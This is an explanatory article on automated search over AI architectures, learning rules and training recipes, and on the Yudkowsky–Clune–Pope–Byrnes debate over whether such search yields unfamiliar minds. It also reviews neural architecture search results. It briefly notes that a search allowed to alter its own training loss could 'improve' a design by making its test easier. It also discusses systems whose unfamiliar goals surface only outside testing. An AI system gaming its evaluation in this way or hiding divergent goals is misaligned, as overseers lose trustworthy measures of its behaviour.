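# Automated search over AI architectures, learning algorithms and training recipes, and whether it leads to unfamiliar minds

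## What do machines search over when they design AI systems?

Automated AI design uses computer search to choose parts of an AI system that engineers would otherwise choose by hand, including its network layout, its learning rule, and its training data and schedule. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces "learning to learn" to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987, and researchers were already searching over network layouts by the end of the 1980s. Today language models do some of the searching. People disagree about how varied the minds that such a search could reach are.

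### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple operations arranged in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photo or codes for pieces of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple curve or cut-off to the sums. The last layer gives an answer, such as the probability that the photo shows a cat. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

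Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a set of examples, and gradient descent lowers that number step by step. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss (how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose a little) and moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction. For example, with a slope of 2 and a step size, or learning rate, of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. The computer does this for every weight at once, many thousands of times, on one batch of examples after another.

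### The training recipe and who chooses it

Gradient descent can't start until somebody has settled a good deal else. The training recipe is everything that determines the trained network apart from chance (chance comes in through the random starting weights and the order of the examples). It has five main parts:

- the architecture, meaning the fixed layout of the network: which operations it applies to its input, in what order and with what connections
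- the learning rule, which turns slopes into changes of weights
- the objective, which is either a loss to lower or a reward to raise
- the data
- the schedule, such as how long training runs and how the learning rate changes along the way

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, describes a small test model in its guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The model's architecture is a 16-layer transformer, the design that recent language models build on. Its training data are 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. Its learning rule is AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate rises to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps, then falls along a curve to a tenth of that over the next 18,000.

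Normally a team of engineers makes these choices, and they rarely start from scratch. The first Qwen models adopted the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Starting from such a baseline, the engineers change one thing at a time and test each change with an ablation, a small training run that otherwise matches the baseline. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The ablations and debugging took 161,280 hours of processor time, compared with 276,480 for the main run. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the team kept a change to the architecture only if it improved performance or brought some other benefit without reducing performance.

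That is already a search run by people, and AI systems are now taking over parts of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors is a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents at the lab also control part of the computing power that goes into the next Gemini models. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

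### Two nested loops

Whoever runs it, the search has the same shape. An inner loop trains one network's weights under one recipe. An outer loop tries out recipes and keeps those whose networks do best. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field that searches over architectures, write this as one minimisation inside another:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a),\, a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \, L_{\text{train}}(w,\, a)$$

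The symbols mean the following.

- $a$ is one candidate design, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, the set of all designs that the search is able to express.
- $w$ is the full list of the network's weights.
- $L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$ is the loss, on the training data, of a network with design $a$ and weights $w$.
- $\arg\min_w$ means "the $w$ that makes this smallest", so $w^*(a)$ stands for the weights at which training under design $a$ ends up.
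- $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on validation data, a separate set of examples that the inner loop never uses.

The right-hand side is the inner loop, and the left-hand side is the outer one. The outer loop fixes the design, and training under that design can't change it. The notation simplifies by treating $w^*(a)$ as a single answer. In practice, many different settings of the weights reach nearly the same loss, and which one training finds depends partly on the random start.

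Suppose an engineer has three candidate designs for a network that tells cats from dogs. The numbers here are invented, and lower is better.

| Design | Training loss, full run | Validation loss, full run | Validation loss, a tenth of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: twenty layers | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| B: twenty layers with shortcuts between them | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| C: five wide layers | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

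The inner loop runs three times, once for each design. The outer loop then compares 0.48, 0.29 and 0.35 and returns B. If it had compared training losses instead, it would have returned A, which has largely memorised its training photos and does badly on new ones. Validation data is held back for this reason. Choosing by the last column would select C, because C learns fastest at the start. An engineer who could run only a tenth of the training would therefore have picked the wrong design, with no sign of the mistake.

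White and colleagues use $a$ for an architecture, but the same form covers other choices. In the survey by Hospedales and colleagues, the outer loop may also choose the starting weights, the learning rule, the loss function, the order in which examples arrive, the training data or the simulator in which a robot practises. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) uses the same two levels to look for a learning algorithm that works on new tasks, by adding up the validation losses over many tasks that share one set of choices. When the search may alter the training loss, the outer score has to stay fixed, because otherwise the search could "improve" a design by making its test easier.

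### Three choices that limit what a search can find

With three candidates, the engineer can try them all. Real searches have too many for that, so someone must first decide which designs to consider (the search space), how to move among them (the search strategy), and how to judge a design without fully training it (the performance estimate). *Neural Architecture Search*, an earlier survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), sorts the field by these three choices.

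The search space sets the hardest limit, since a search can't return a design that its space doesn't contain. Even a very large space can have little variety. NASNet, a popular space for image recognition, contains about 10^35 architectures, but they are all stacks of two small building blocks, and the search only changes what is inside the blocks. NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 architectures and is modelled on ResNet and Inception, two networks that engineers designed by hand. Elsken and colleagues concluded that in image classification "the found architectures cannot differ fundamentally" from existing ones, because researchers had put so much of their own know-how into the space. White and colleagues note that a large space built from more primitive parts may contain something truly novel, but the search has to run for longer to find anything good.

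A language model that writes network code directly isn't restricted to a fixed list of options and could in principle write anything. But Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that such a model has learned about architectures from the research literature. Its proposals presumably lean towards what that literature contains.

The search strategy determines which of the possible designs get tried. In the system that Jeong and colleagues built, a language model designs a first network, then divides it into as many as 20 slots with up to eight interchangeable modules for each. That allows up to 8^20 combinations, or about 10^18. A conventional search then tries at most 160 of them, beginning with the first network, versions of it with one or two slots changed, and some random combinations. With so few trials, the result depends heavily on the starting points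 and the size of each step. A strategy that always builds on the current best design finds a decent one quickly but may then try only similar designs. One remedy that Elsken and colleagues describe is to discard the oldest design in the pool at each round, rather than the worst, so that an early success can't dominate indefinitely.

Training every candidate in full can take thousands of days of processor time, so most searches estimate a design's full-size performance from a smaller training run, called a proxy task. The run may be shorter, or use less data, lower-resolution images or a smaller version of the network. Jeong and colleagues train each candidate for 30% of the planned time, up to one hour, and give only the eight best a full run. They also limit memory to 11 gigabytes, which excludes any design that needs more, however good it might have been.

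Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking of designs can change dramatically when the proxy is too different from the full evaluation, which is the danger listed in the last column of the table. Engineers who work by hand face the same problem. Hugging Face treats a change that hurts in a small run as safe to rule out for a large one, and is more careful about changes that help. This is a sensible way to save money, but it discards any design that starts badly and does well only at scale. A search that uses a proxy task does the same thing automatically. If very unusual designs tend to start slowly, which is possible but not established, proxies would keep the results closer to what people already know.

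The main families of method differ mostly in strategy and in which part of the recipe they vary:

- Random search draws designs blindly from the space and keeps the best.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of designs, makes small changes to the good ones and tests the offspring.
- In reinforcement learning, a controller network proposes designs and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.
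- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next design worth testing.
- Weight-sharing methods train one oversized network that contains all the candidates as parts, and some of them choose among the parts by gradient descent.
- Population-based training runs many networks side by side, copies the better ones over the worse and varies their settings while training goes on.
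- A learned optimizer is a learning rule that itself came out of training or search.
- Language-model agents, which write and run code over many steps, propose changes to programs or whole experiments and keep what tests well.
- Open-ended search keeps designs because they are new or interesting, without pushing towards one fixed target.

### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

When people say that automated search might produce something alien, they can mean three things. An unfamiliar design is an architecture, learning rule or recipe unlike those that people have written, and anyone can check for one by reading the code. Unfamiliar internals are representations or computations in a trained network unlike those found in networks made by standard recipes. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes its input. Finding unfamiliar internals requires taking measurements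 inside the trained network. A system has unfamiliar goals if what it tends to pursue is unlike what systems made by standard recipes pursue. This sense matters for systems that act and hardly applies to a network that sorts photos. Identifying unfamiliar goals requires observing the system in many situations.

A network's design can become unfamiliar while its internal activity stays the same. Suppose fifty extra layers are inserted into a trained photo classifier, each with weights that pass its input along unchanged. No engineer would design such a network, yet it gives the same answer to every photo. The activity in the original layers is also the same, and the new layers only repeat it. Search methods use this trick, which Elsken and colleagues describe under the name "network morphism", to enlarge a network without training it again from scratch. The match lasts only until training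 resumes, because the extra layers may then start to change their input.

An outer loop that scores only accuracy can't distinguish the padded network from the original. In the formula, the trained weights matter only through $L_{\text{val}}$, which depends only on the network's answers to the validation examples. Two networks that give the same answers therefore get the same score, even if they work differently inside. Methods that run the outer loop by gradient descent also calculate how the score would change with the weights and the design, but this information favours one kind of internal working over another only where the difference affects the answers. Similarly, two game-playing agents with different goals rank equally if they collect equal reward in every test game, even if they would behave quite differently in a game that the test left out.

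Engineers can add other criteria to the score used to compare candidates, and some already weigh accuracy against the size or speed of the network. To select for familiar internals in the same way, they would need a measure of familiarity that takes little enough compute to run on every candidate.

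## Why might automated search produce stranger minds, and why might it not?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pictures the space of possible minds as a large sphere, with all of humanity as a tiny dot inside it. The dot sits within a region of minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people, and that region sits within a larger one of whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds everything else that could think, including AI designs too odd for either region.

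The dot is small because humans reproduce sexually. The genes of any two parents have to fit together well enough to build a working child, so the whole species shares one brain design. This constraint doesn't apply to AI designs. In Yudkowsky's view, two of them could differ more from each other than a person differs from a petunia.

Yudkowsky supports this with a counting argument. A design that takes $n$ bits to write down is one of $2^n$ designs of that length. If minds can take up to a trillion bits, there are roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. Each candidate could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or confirm a claim that at least one does. He concludes that people shouldn't talk about what "AIs" will do as if AIs were a species.

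This seems right as a warning against careless generalisation, but it is incomplete as a forecast because it counts designs without considering how likely anyone is to build them. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits describe nothing that thinks, and engineers and search algorithms will only try a tiny, very biased sample of the rest. The map is relevant to automated search only if there is some reason to think that machines would sample designs more widely than people do.

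### Clune's case for variety

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, offers a reason. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, compares two routes to general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as humans. On the manual route, researchers invent the parts one by one and then work out how to combine them. Clune's list of parts that might be needed has more than fifty entries and is far from complete. The other route is an AI-generating algorithm, which works out as many of the parts as possible for itself. It has three pillars:

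- searching for architectures
- searching for learning algorithms
- generating the environments in which systems learn, which may be data sets, tasks or whole virtual worlds

Clune thinks this could work for two main reasons. One is that learned systems tend to replace hand-built ones. Engineers used to write the edge and texture detectors for computer vision by hand, but from about 2012 networks learned their own and did better. The other is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced human intelligence, although it used an enormous amount of computation.

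Clune considers the environments the hardest and least explored pillar. One early attempt is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, which trains simulated robots to cross obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and changes it slightly. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots, then assigns it a copy of the robot that performs best on it. POET keeps adding courses and robots this way, with no fixed target. But it could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never create a different kind of task, such as opening a door or playing chess.

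Clune's group also trained one network to generate training data for another. The generated images looked nothing like handwriting, but a student network trained on them learned to read real handwritten digits, and did so four times faster than it would have from real examples. The student learned an ordinary skill from very alien data, but this result concerns only accuracy, so the student's internal workings may or may not have been ordinary too.

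Clune expects generating algorithms to produce "a much wider diversity of intelligent beings" than human engineers would, because people can only build what they can imagine and understand. A generating algorithm doesn't have that limit, and different runs would presumably take different paths. Researchers could even set up a run to look for kinds of mind that earlier runs had not produced.

Automated search might not produce stranger minds, because human imagination is only one of the things that keep designs alike. A machine-made design still has to learn something, run on the available chips and do well in the environments it is given. People also define the search space, and Clune accepts that an AI-generating algorithm would start from some human-chosen parts, such as neural networks.

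Clune also suggests ways to keep the environments relevant to people, most of which would narrow the range of minds. Researchers could confine the generator to simulators with our laws of physics, or have it draw its tasks from textbooks and online videos. It could also favour environments in which skills from earlier ones carry over. If the resulting mind were still alien, Clune thinks a truly general intelligence and its makers could presumably learn to communicate.

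### Pope's case for a compact set of minds

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) replies to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky repeated the picture of the sphere and compared humans to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), thinks the picture is misleading because we can learn little from the size of the sphere about the minds that anyone is likely to build.

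Part of Pope's argument is that real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill the space they are in. They lie along thin strands with enormous gaps between them, like a thread tangled up in a room. Locating a point in the room takes three numbers, but locating a point on the thread takes only one, the distance along it, so the thread has an intrinsic dimension of one. Pope expects the powerful minds of the near future to have a very low intrinsic dimension compared with the space of all minds, for three reasons.

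Pope argues that few learning processes work well. Pope lists eleven adventurous ideas that researchers have tried, including evolved architectures, learned optimizers that optimize themselves, and networks that can edit their own weights, and says that most of them don't work very well. The approach that does work is a lot of self-supervised prediction, in which a network learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, followed by a little reinforcement learning. Pope thinks the brain learns in much the same way. The researchers were looking for something good at language and mostly weren't trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that there aren't many other options.

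The data are also limited. When Pope wrote, powerful AI systems learned mostly from human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Finally, a learning process is far simpler than the data it learns from, so it contributes less to the finished mind. Pope thinks most of the difference between a transformer that handles images and one that handles language comes from their training data.

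The comparison with the brain is the least convincing of these arguments. "Mostly prediction, with some reward" is loose enough to describe very different machines, and the people who invented artificial neurons had real ones in mind, so the two cases are not independent. The argument about data is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to Clune's three pillars. If data matter most, searching over architectures and learning algorithms should change a mind little, but generating new environments could change it a lot, because the environments are the data.

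Pope doubts that generated environments can replace human data for open-ended work. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned without any human games, but only because a computer can simulate as many games of Go as needed and score each one exactly. Nobody can automatically generate and score a million scientific advances. The doubt is weaker for programming and mathematics, where computers can check many answers, than for a subject like history.

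### What Pope's two results show

Pope cites two papers as evidence. One is about stitching, which means joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. This usually fails even when both networks have learned the same thing, because they represent it in different coordinates. The paper's solution is to use relative representations, which describe each input by how similar its encoding is to the encodings of some reference inputs.

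A made-up example with two-number codes shows why this helps.

| Photo | Code in network 1 | Code in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Reference dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New photo | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The second network's codes are the first network's rotated by 90 degrees, so the numbers in them differ. We can measure the similarity between two codes by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. In both networks, the new photo's similarity is 0.8 to the cat and 0.6 to the dog. If the later layers have learned to use these similarities, they can take them from either network without retraining.

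According to Pope, such stitching works for separate training runs with the same or similar architectures and data. That is good evidence that different random starting weights don't lead to very different minds. It is much weaker evidence about unusual recipes, because the networks all came from similar recipes. Successful stitching also shows only that the early layers supply the information the later layers use. The early layers might also compute other things that the later layers don't use.

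The other paper trains an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. The weights take the form

$$w = w_0 + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_{40} d_{40}$$

where $w_0$ is the list of starting weights and each $d_i$ is a direction, a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once. Training adjusts only the numbers $c_1$ to $c_{40}$, which set how far to go in each direction. Where the directions come from matters a great deal. The researchers first trained the network in the ordinary way, recorded the path that its weights took, and extracted the directions from that path. The 40-number run therefore retraces a route that a full training run had already found.

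The result shows that one network's path through training is surprisingly simple. Another random start might need a different 40 directions. A different architecture has a different list of weights, so its networks aren't in this space at all, and we can't use the number 40 to work out how far away they are. A low dimension also doesn't imply a short distance, since two points on a single line can be far apart. Pope acknowledges that ordinary training, which adjusts every weight, is much less restricted, but still expects realistic training to produce a set of minds with a tiny intrinsic dimension.

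Pope summarizes both results as implying little variation "given similar training setups". Whether the results apply to automated search depends largely on that condition, since the worry is that a search will find a setup that isn't similar.

### Replies to Pope

One reader replied under the post that even if Pope's geometry is correct, it is compatible with Yudkowsky's picture. If minds can vary in 40 ways and humans differ from one another in only three of them, humans are still a dot in the space of possible minds. Pope answered that architecture and optimizer contribute little information compared with training data, so human-like data can bring a network surprisingly close to a human mind, even without the brain's quirks. But Pope admitted that huge gaps remain between what a language model learns from and what a brain in effect learns to do.

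Another reader objected that the set of likely minds could be compact and still extend far beyond anything human, and that a mind's values matter more than its architecture. Pope had meant the set to include values, and pointed out that the post's sketch of mind space puts some AI minds far from any human one. Pope claims that likely minds are much more alike than the sphere implies, which still allows for some strange ones, so the two sides are closer here than the post's title suggests.

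The claim that data matter most also drew an everyday counterexample from one reader, who said that a dog punished for something will avoid doing it even when nobody is watching, whereas a cat will do it again as soon as it can't be caught. This is an anecdote about pets, and evolution gave both animals instincts that a network with random starting weights doesn't have. But it shows what a counterexample to Pope would look like: two learners that draw different conclusions from the same data.

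### Tuning an algorithm or inventing one

The more of the designing a search does, the further it can get from human designs. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with something like the full range of human abilities), distinguishes two cases in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In one, a search adjusts a handful of settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, in an algorithm that people wrote and understand. Byrnes puts architecture search in this group.

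In the other case, the search is the "lead designer". It determines what the algorithm fundamentally is, and people who inspect the result can't explain why it learns anything. For instance, the algorithm might plan by exploring a tree of possible moves and learn from rewards that it generates itself, without its programmers knowing that it does either. Evolution was the lead designer of the human brain. Byrnes expects people to keep that role for AGI and leave the tuning to automated search.

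Part of the reason is the track record. Byrnes argues that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, much as engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and testing prototypes, not by simulating the evolution of wings.

This might also continue because automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are very complicated. An image classifier can run thousands of times a second and has to contain a lot of information about what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer for a single run, and it rests on a few general principles that people can think of themselves.

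Byrnes's best argument is probably that slow trials would give a search too little information. If each trial ends only in a decision to keep or discard a design, 50 trials yield at most 50 bits, enough to pick one design out of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Even the narrow NASNet space has $10^{35}$ architectures, so picking one would take about 116 bits. Byrnes thinks that a single trial of a candidate AGI, learning about the world from scratch, would take at least weeks and perhaps more than a year. A search would then get dozens of bits, which is enough to tune a human design but far too few to invent an unfamiliar one.

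The argument depends on trials being slow and their results uninformative. Proxy tasks make trials much faster, but they can mislead the search. The full log of a failed run also contains far more than one bit of information, and a language-model agent can read it. Such an agent can also use what it already knows, so not all the information has to come from the trials. But much of that knowledge comes from human work, so relying on it is unlikely to make the resulting minds stranger.

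Byrnes's last argument is that an algorithm hidden in a neural network's weights would run slowly. A large enough network can in principle imitate any algorithm, but only with the operations it has, which are mostly matrix multiplications. If the hidden algorithm needs to sort a list, the network has to build a clumsy sorter out of multiplications, while a programmer would use the chip's fast built-in operations. Byrnes expects a slowdown of several orders of magnitude. A search that writes ordinary program code doesn't have the same slowdown, and people can at least read the code.

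### Replies to Byrnes

The first reply under the post accused Byrnes of ignoring counterexamples. In one, John Co-Reyes and colleagues had searched for reinforcement learning loss functions, and the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that people had invented decades earlier. Byrnes answered that the search had contributed at most 104 bits, because it chose among fewer than $2^{104}$ candidates. On his account, people had written all the code around the loss function, probably thousands of lines, and had designed the search space so that it could express existing methods. They could also easily explain why the winning loss function made sense.

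In another reply, a reader questioned the comparison with flying machines. The reader argued that gradient descent is itself an automated search, so machine learning already depends on search on an enormous scale, and its future successes may well come from search too. Byrnes conceded that arguments from track records are limited. The same reader thought that fully automated design would need much more computation than people had hoped, but didn't think this ruled it out. The reader also expected a well-chosen network to run almost any useful algorithm with far less than ten times the computation. Byrnes kept to the larger estimate for simple networks but agreed that someone could investigate the question further.

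Several readers brought up GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that gradient descent found and nobody wrote. Byrnes accepts that this is a kind of learning but doubts that it could build up knowledge indefinitely, since it doesn't change the model's weights. The case also shows that a procedure nobody designed needn't be unfamiliar, because this one arises in networks made by quite standard recipes.

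Part of the disagreement was over what counts as "human-designed". A reader who commented on a draft expected people to specify at most a few large modules and automated training to determine the rest, including how the system updates its own weights. Byrnes thought it quite plausible that a search would determine hundreds or even a few thousand bits of wiring, but would still call the algorithm human-designed as long as people could explain how it learns.

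### Predictions that could settle it

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, complains that the two offer no theory that data could refute. The map of possible minds has this problem. However many familiar minds people find, there could still be strange ones elsewhere on it. Pope's claim that the set of likely minds is "surprisingly small" is also hard to test until somebody says how to measure the distance between two minds. But applied to automated search, the two views do lead to different expectations:

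- **Freer search spaces.** If human imagination is what holds designs back, a search should return less and less familiar designs as people take their own parts out of its space. If few designs work well, it should keep coming back to known ones and their close relatives. Byrnes would add that engineers should be able to read a winning learning algorithm and explain why it works.
- **Same data, different recipes.** On Pope's view, changing the architecture or the learning rule should alter a network's representations less than changing the data does, and stitching should work even between a standard network and one with a very odd design. If designs matter more than that, stitching should start to fail as they get odder.
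- **Repeated runs.** Clune expects separate runs of a generating algorithm to end in different kinds of mind. If the set of workable minds is compact, runs with similar environments should end up in much the same place.
- **Behaviour in new situations.** If strange designs bring strange goals, systems that score equally well in training should behave differently once they leave it, and more so than systems made by standard recipes.

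Generated environments are harder to use as a test, because a mind trained without human data could turn out strange on either view. The disagreement there is over whether such a mind would be capable. Clune thinks an AI-generating algorithm will probably be the first to reach general AI, while Pope expects the powerful systems of the near future to keep learning mostly from people.

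## What has neural architecture search found?

Neural architecture search has a long enough record for us to check whether automated design leads away from human designs. Usually, people write a list of parts and a conventional algorithm chooses among them. Between 2016 and 2019, such searches used a great deal of computation to produce image classifiers slightly more accurate than the best human-designed ones. Later tests showed that random choices from the same lists did nearly as well, and most of the winning designs were new arrangements of familiar parts.

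### How many designs a menu contains

Suppose a language model has 16 layers and each layer can be one of three kinds. An attention layer lets each word draw on any earlier word, a state-space layer carries forward a running summary of fixed size, and a feed-forward layer processes each word separately. With three options at each of 16 positions, the number of designs is

$$3^{16} = 43{,}046{,}721$$

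A search that trains 1,000 of the 43 million designs tries about one in 43,000. It cannot find a design with a fourth kind of part unless an engineer adds that part to the menu. Adding it raises the number of possible designs about a hundredfold, to $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, and 99% of those use the new part at least once.

The early searches mostly designed image classifiers. Their options included convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image to detect a local pattern, and pooling, which replaces each patch with its average or largest value. Another option was skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The usual tests were CIFAR-10, with 60,000 tiny photos in ten classes, and ImageNet, with more than a million photos in 1,000 classes.

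### A controller that learns from rewards

The modern wave began with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network, the controller, to design others:

1. The controller writes a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks the height and width of the convolution's grid (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of such grids, and the earlier layers that supply the input.
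2. A program builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 photos.
3. The network's accuracy on another 5,000 photos, cubed, becomes the reward.
4. The controller's weights change so that choices from well-rewarded designs become more likely.

The last step moves the controller's weights, $\theta$, in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

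Here $m$ is the number of designs in a batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices in design $k$, $R_k$ is that design's reward, and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. The $\nabla_\theta$ term is the change in the controller's weights that would make a choice more probable. The weights move in that direction if the design's reward is above the average, and in the opposite direction otherwise. Every choice in a good design gets the same credit, whether or not it helped, so it takes a great many designs to identify which choices mattered.

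Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, 800 at a time. According to White and colleagues, this took 800 graphics processors (GPUs) two weeks, or about 30 years of computing on a single GPU. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar version of DenseNet, a hand-designed network. A more efficient version of DenseNet had an error rate of 3.46%.

People also contributed to the 3.65% error rate. They fixed the positions of two pooling layers, made the controller work in blocks of three layers, and widened every layer after the search. Before the widening, the error rate was 4.47%.

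The controller did better on text, where it designed a recurrent cell, the unit that updates a network's memory after each word. The cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard test, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.)

### Evolution that discards the oldest

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with a simpler procedure. It used the NASNet menu, whose two building blocks are called cells.

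1. Train 100 random designs to form a pool.
2. Draw 25 designs from the pool at random and copy the most accurate.
3. Make one small random change to the copy, such as swapping a convolution for pooling or taking an input from somewhere else in the cell.
4. Train the copy, add it to the pool, and remove the oldest design.
5. Repeat until 20,000 networks have been through training, then return the most accurate of them all.

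Real and colleagues suspect that removing the oldest design helps because training is noisy, and a mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck. When every member of the pool is soon removed, a design lasts only if its descendants score well each time they train from scratch. They got the result they expected on a toy problem in which noise was the only difficulty.

Each run used 450 GPUs for about seven days. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at a standard size. NASNet-A, which a later controller had found in the same search space, scored 82.7%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison scored 81.5%. Enlarged to 469 million weights, AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9%, a record at the time. Over five repeats, evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, and both beat random search.

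### Gradient descent over a mixture of parts

Evolution and reinforcement learning both learn one number from each trained network, which is why they need thousands of them. DARTS, the method of Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, trains a single network in which every position runs all the operations on the menu and blends their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

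Here, $x$ is the input to that position, $\mathcal{O}$ is the menu, $o(x)$ is the output of one operation, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for that operation. The fraction turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If convolution, pooling and a skip connection have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Because the shares vary smoothly, the computer can calculate how the validation loss would change if any score rose a little. DARTS then alternates between adjusting the scores to lower the validation loss and adjusting the network's weights to lower the training loss. Fully training the network for every setting of the scores would take too much computation, so DARTS estimates the result from a single training step. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the weights, and trains the resulting network from scratch.

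The search needed the separate validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned the scores and weights on the same photos, the resulting design had an error of 4.16%, worse than the design found by random search.

DARTS searched a space of about $10^{18}$ possible designs in four GPU-days and reached an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10. But it computes gradients only for the operations that people included in the search, so the gradients can't guide it to one they left out.

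### Random choices did nearly as well

Liu and colleagues also tried random search, which reached 3.29%, clearly worse than DARTS, but it had compared only 24 designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer computing budget and tested two versions. The first trained over 700 random designs and stopped the weak ones early. The second trained one large set of shared weights, switching on a different random design for each batch of photos. It then used those weights to score thousands more random designs and retrained the best from scratch.

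| Search | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random, shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random, early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random, 24 designs | 4 | 3.29% |

The methods in the first two rows used different menus from the rest, so only DARTS and the random searches can be compared fairly. On text, random search with shared weights beat DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7, but a repeat with other random seeds gave 56.5. A hand-made network with a better output layer had already reached 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

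In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random selection on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the method eight times, drew eight designs at random from the same set of possible designs, trained all sixteen in the same way and compared the averages. The method's designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

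Yang and colleagues think this is because the menus contain hardly any bad designs. They fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS menu, and every one scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Retraining a design from another random start moved its score by up to 0.39 points, so part of any ranking is luck. A deliberately worse menu, with plainer and less efficient convolutions, lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. They give most of the credit to the overall layout, which people designed.

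Training mattered more than the choice of design. Tricks such as blanking out a square of each photo, together with longer training and wider layers, added more than 3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best search method added 0.69.

Search can still be useful. Zoph and Le found that their method beat random search with the same number of trials, and Real and colleagues found the same for theirs. But when almost every option in a search space works, performance gives little basis for favoring one kind of design over another, whether familiar or strange.

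### How unfamiliar were the winners?

The winning cells look odd, with operations connected in irregular ways that are hard to explain. Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much of that oddness matters. They studied the best 5% of more than 50,000 designs from the DARTS menu, which random sampling and more than ten search methods had produced. They estimated how replacing each operation in a design would change its accuracy, then checked the main findings by training real networks.

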